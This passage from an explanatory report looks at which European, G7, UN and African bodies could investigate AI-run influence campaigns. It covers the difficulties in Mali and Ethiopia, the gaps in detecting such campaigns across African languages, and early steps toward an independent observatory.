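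The European Democracy Shield, which the EU announced in November 2025, is a broader plan to protect elections and public debate. The European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield (EDS)* describes it as a non-legislative initiative, so it doesn't itself create new legal duties for platforms. Its main new institution, the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, opened in February 2026. The European Commission (2026) calls the Centre a "voluntary strategic hub", and the Centre must respect the powers of national governments.

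All 27 EU member states take part in the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, as do the European Parliament, the European Commission and the European External Action Service, and candidate countries can join. The Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience* lists early warning and faster response among the Centre's aims, though most of the Centre's events in 2026 were meetings and training sessions. In Free Press Unlimited's *We call for a European Centre for Democratic Resilience*, press-freedom groups warn that the Centre shouldn't become "just another hub" and ask for firm protection of media freedom in how it is run.

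The G7 set up its Rapid Response Mechanism at a 2018 summit in Canada, which still chairs it and provides its secretariat. The EU is also a member, and Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Sweden and NATO are associates. Officials in each government act as contact points. This lets governments exchange sensitive information, but those governments also decide what the public learns.

Scientists have more control over the International Panel on the Information Environment, which researchers founded in 2023 and modelled on the UN's climate panel. It reviews published research on subjects such as misinformation and AI. In 2025, it reported 215 incidents involving generative AI around elections in 2024. The panel has no right to private platform data and doesn't investigate individual networks for regulators.

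In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other participants. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, including Maria Ressa, who co-wrote the *Science* paper. The panel can assess research on AI-run influence campaigns in its reports, but neither it nor the dialogue has a mandate to investigate a particular campaign.

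| Body | Who controls it | Evidence it uses | What it can do about a swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEAS | EU institutions and governments | Mostly public posts | Expose foreign campaigns and support sanctions |
| European Centre for Democratic Resilience | EU institutions and governments | Whatever members share | Coordinate warnings and responses |
| G7 Rapid Response Mechanism | Governments | Members' own monitoring | Share intelligence and monitor elections together |
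| International Panel on the Information Environment | Researchers | Published research | Assess what is known about threats and remedies |
| UN panel and dialogue | Experts and governments, respectively | Published research and members' views | Advise and discuss |

The EEAS and the G7 mechanism focus on foreign threats, so neither would investigate the landowner's campaign against the flood tax. None of these bodies has both the independence from governments and the access to private platform data that the observatory would need to investigate swarms at home and abroad.

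### What if a government is behind the campaign?

In their October paper, Schroeder and colleagues examine two African countries where an observatory's work would be particularly hard. In Mali, many groups compete to influence opinion, while in Ethiopia the state plays a much larger part in organising campaigns.

Mali's army, separatist and jihadist groups, foreign governments and private contractors promote their own versions of the country's war. Bloggers and ordinary citizens report events because professional journalists often work under threat, and Malians abroad contribute much of the discussion. An investigator who saw hundreds of accounts spread the same unconfirmed report of an attack couldn't easily tell whether it was a campaign or frightened people passing on news.

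Journalists might help, but they too face pressure. In one survey, about 68 per cent of Malian journalists and media workers said they worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security and justice. An observatory that relied on reporters and whistleblowers to make up for missing platform data could therefore find neither in Mali.

Foreign governments with a seat on an international body may also have influence operations of their own to hide. In December 2020, the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described French and Russian networks that competed for African audiences, including in Mali. Facebook linked the French network to people associated with the military of France, a member of both the EU and the G7.

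Ethiopia's government has organised what researchers call a "media army" and used paid activists, influencers and supporters abroad. During the 2020–2022 civil war, pro-government campaigns on Twitter portrayed the Tigray People's Liberation Front as a threat to the country's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial. More recently, former officials and pro-government accounts have spread AI-generated material supporting Ethiopia's ambition to gain access to the Red Sea.

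Many participants in such campaigns are real people who agree with the message, so a search for fake accounts would miss them. The observatory would need evidence that the state had paid them or told them what to post. The government also uses the language of fact-checking in its communications. If it joined an official verification network, it could use its membership to present attacks on critics as impartial findings.

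Exposing an influence operation can also harm the public. Before Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The government then blocked Facebook for everyone, including opposition supporters who relied on it. An observatory that published a similar finding would have to consider how the government might retaliate and how citizens could still get news.

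The October paper proposes regional networks for early warning and verification. The African Union, the West African bloc ECOWAS and the East African bloc IGAD already work together on matters such as election observation and peace talks. They could extend this cooperation to AI-run influence campaigns, especially around elections, ceasefires and constitutional changes. Regional staff would understand local politics better than staff in Brussels or Ottawa.

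But these organisations answer to governments. The African Union suspended Mali after a coup in 2021, and Mali left ECOWAS in January 2025. Ethiopia belongs to IGAD and hosts the African Union's headquarters. A regional network would therefore have little reach in Mali and might hesitate to accuse Ethiopia. Schroeder and colleagues want civil society and other outside groups to take part so that governments can't turn the network into a tool of censorship. Those groups would also need the right to send evidence directly to researchers abroad and publish it without a member state's approval.

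### Could the observatory see countries that platforms neglect?

The observatory would record the most incidents where it had the most data and staff. Suppose two countries each experience 100 campaigns. If investigators find 60 in one and 15 in the other, the less protected country will look safer. In EEAS's record for 2025, Côte d'Ivoire is the only African country among the 15 with the most incidents. The analysts caution that they don't cover all languages or regions.

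A model that handles standard text in a language may still misunderstand the people who speak it. It can miss an insult that only local people recognise as a call to violence, or mistake a common saying for a script shared by coordinated accounts. Many people also switch between languages in a single message. Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors separately for each language, dialect and style of communication, with people who know the local history and idioms. An average score across all languages could hide a detector's failure in one of them.

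Better detectors would still need data. The EU's rules on researcher access don't require platforms to provide data for studies of African politics unconnected to risks in the EU. Researchers once mapped how 56,505 Malian Twitter accounts followed one another, but the end of free academic access has made such work much harder. Political organisers in Ghana, Nigeria and Zimbabwe also rely on WhatsApp, where encryption prevents the company from reading private messages. Investigators would have to depend on users to forward suspicious messages, and would see only what those users had noticed.

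A published finding must also reach the people the campaign reached. Radio was the most widely used news source across the 38 African countries that the polling organisation Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025. A false impression of public opinion can spread from social media to a radio talk show, whose listeners may never see a correction posted online. Local radio stations would therefore be useful members of the observatory, because they could report rumours to it and broadcast its findings in the languages people speak at home.

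### Has anyone started to build it?

No organisation appears to have opened the observatory by early December 2026. In June, EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit group in Brussels, held a webinar with Schroeder that presented the observatory as a "flagship proposal". In July, Schroeder was still arguing for an observatory and renewed access to platform data, according to Hestvik (2026), in *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms*.

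Recent diplomacy has been about AI in general. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to have AI systems tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. A large swarm might qualify as a serious incident, but the reported commitments don't specifically mention influence operations. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Such a framework could include an observatory, although his reported appeal didn't propose one.

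Some of the parts already exist or are in development. The webinar's organisers listed possible components: a shared classification of swarms, a collection of cases, simulations, detection signals and prototype AI shields. The observatory could also use campaigns from the simulator IO Factory to train investigators and check whether two teams reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, as long as it hid the records of who planned each campaign.

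EEAS analysts already encode every incident in STIX, a standard format that cybersecurity teams use to exchange information about attacks. If universities and NGOs used it too, they could combine their cases without first agreeing on who should govern an observatory. They would still need a common standard of proof, because a shared format also makes it easy to pass on mistakes.

The European Centre for Democratic Resilience has scheduled a workshop on common concepts, methods and standards for 23 November 2026. It is also recruiting researchers, fact-checkers, media organisations and civil-society groups for a platform that will share expertise and help identify new threats. Applications are open until 17 January 2027. The European Commission promises to respect the members' independence, but the platform is meant to support a centre that governments and EU institutions run.
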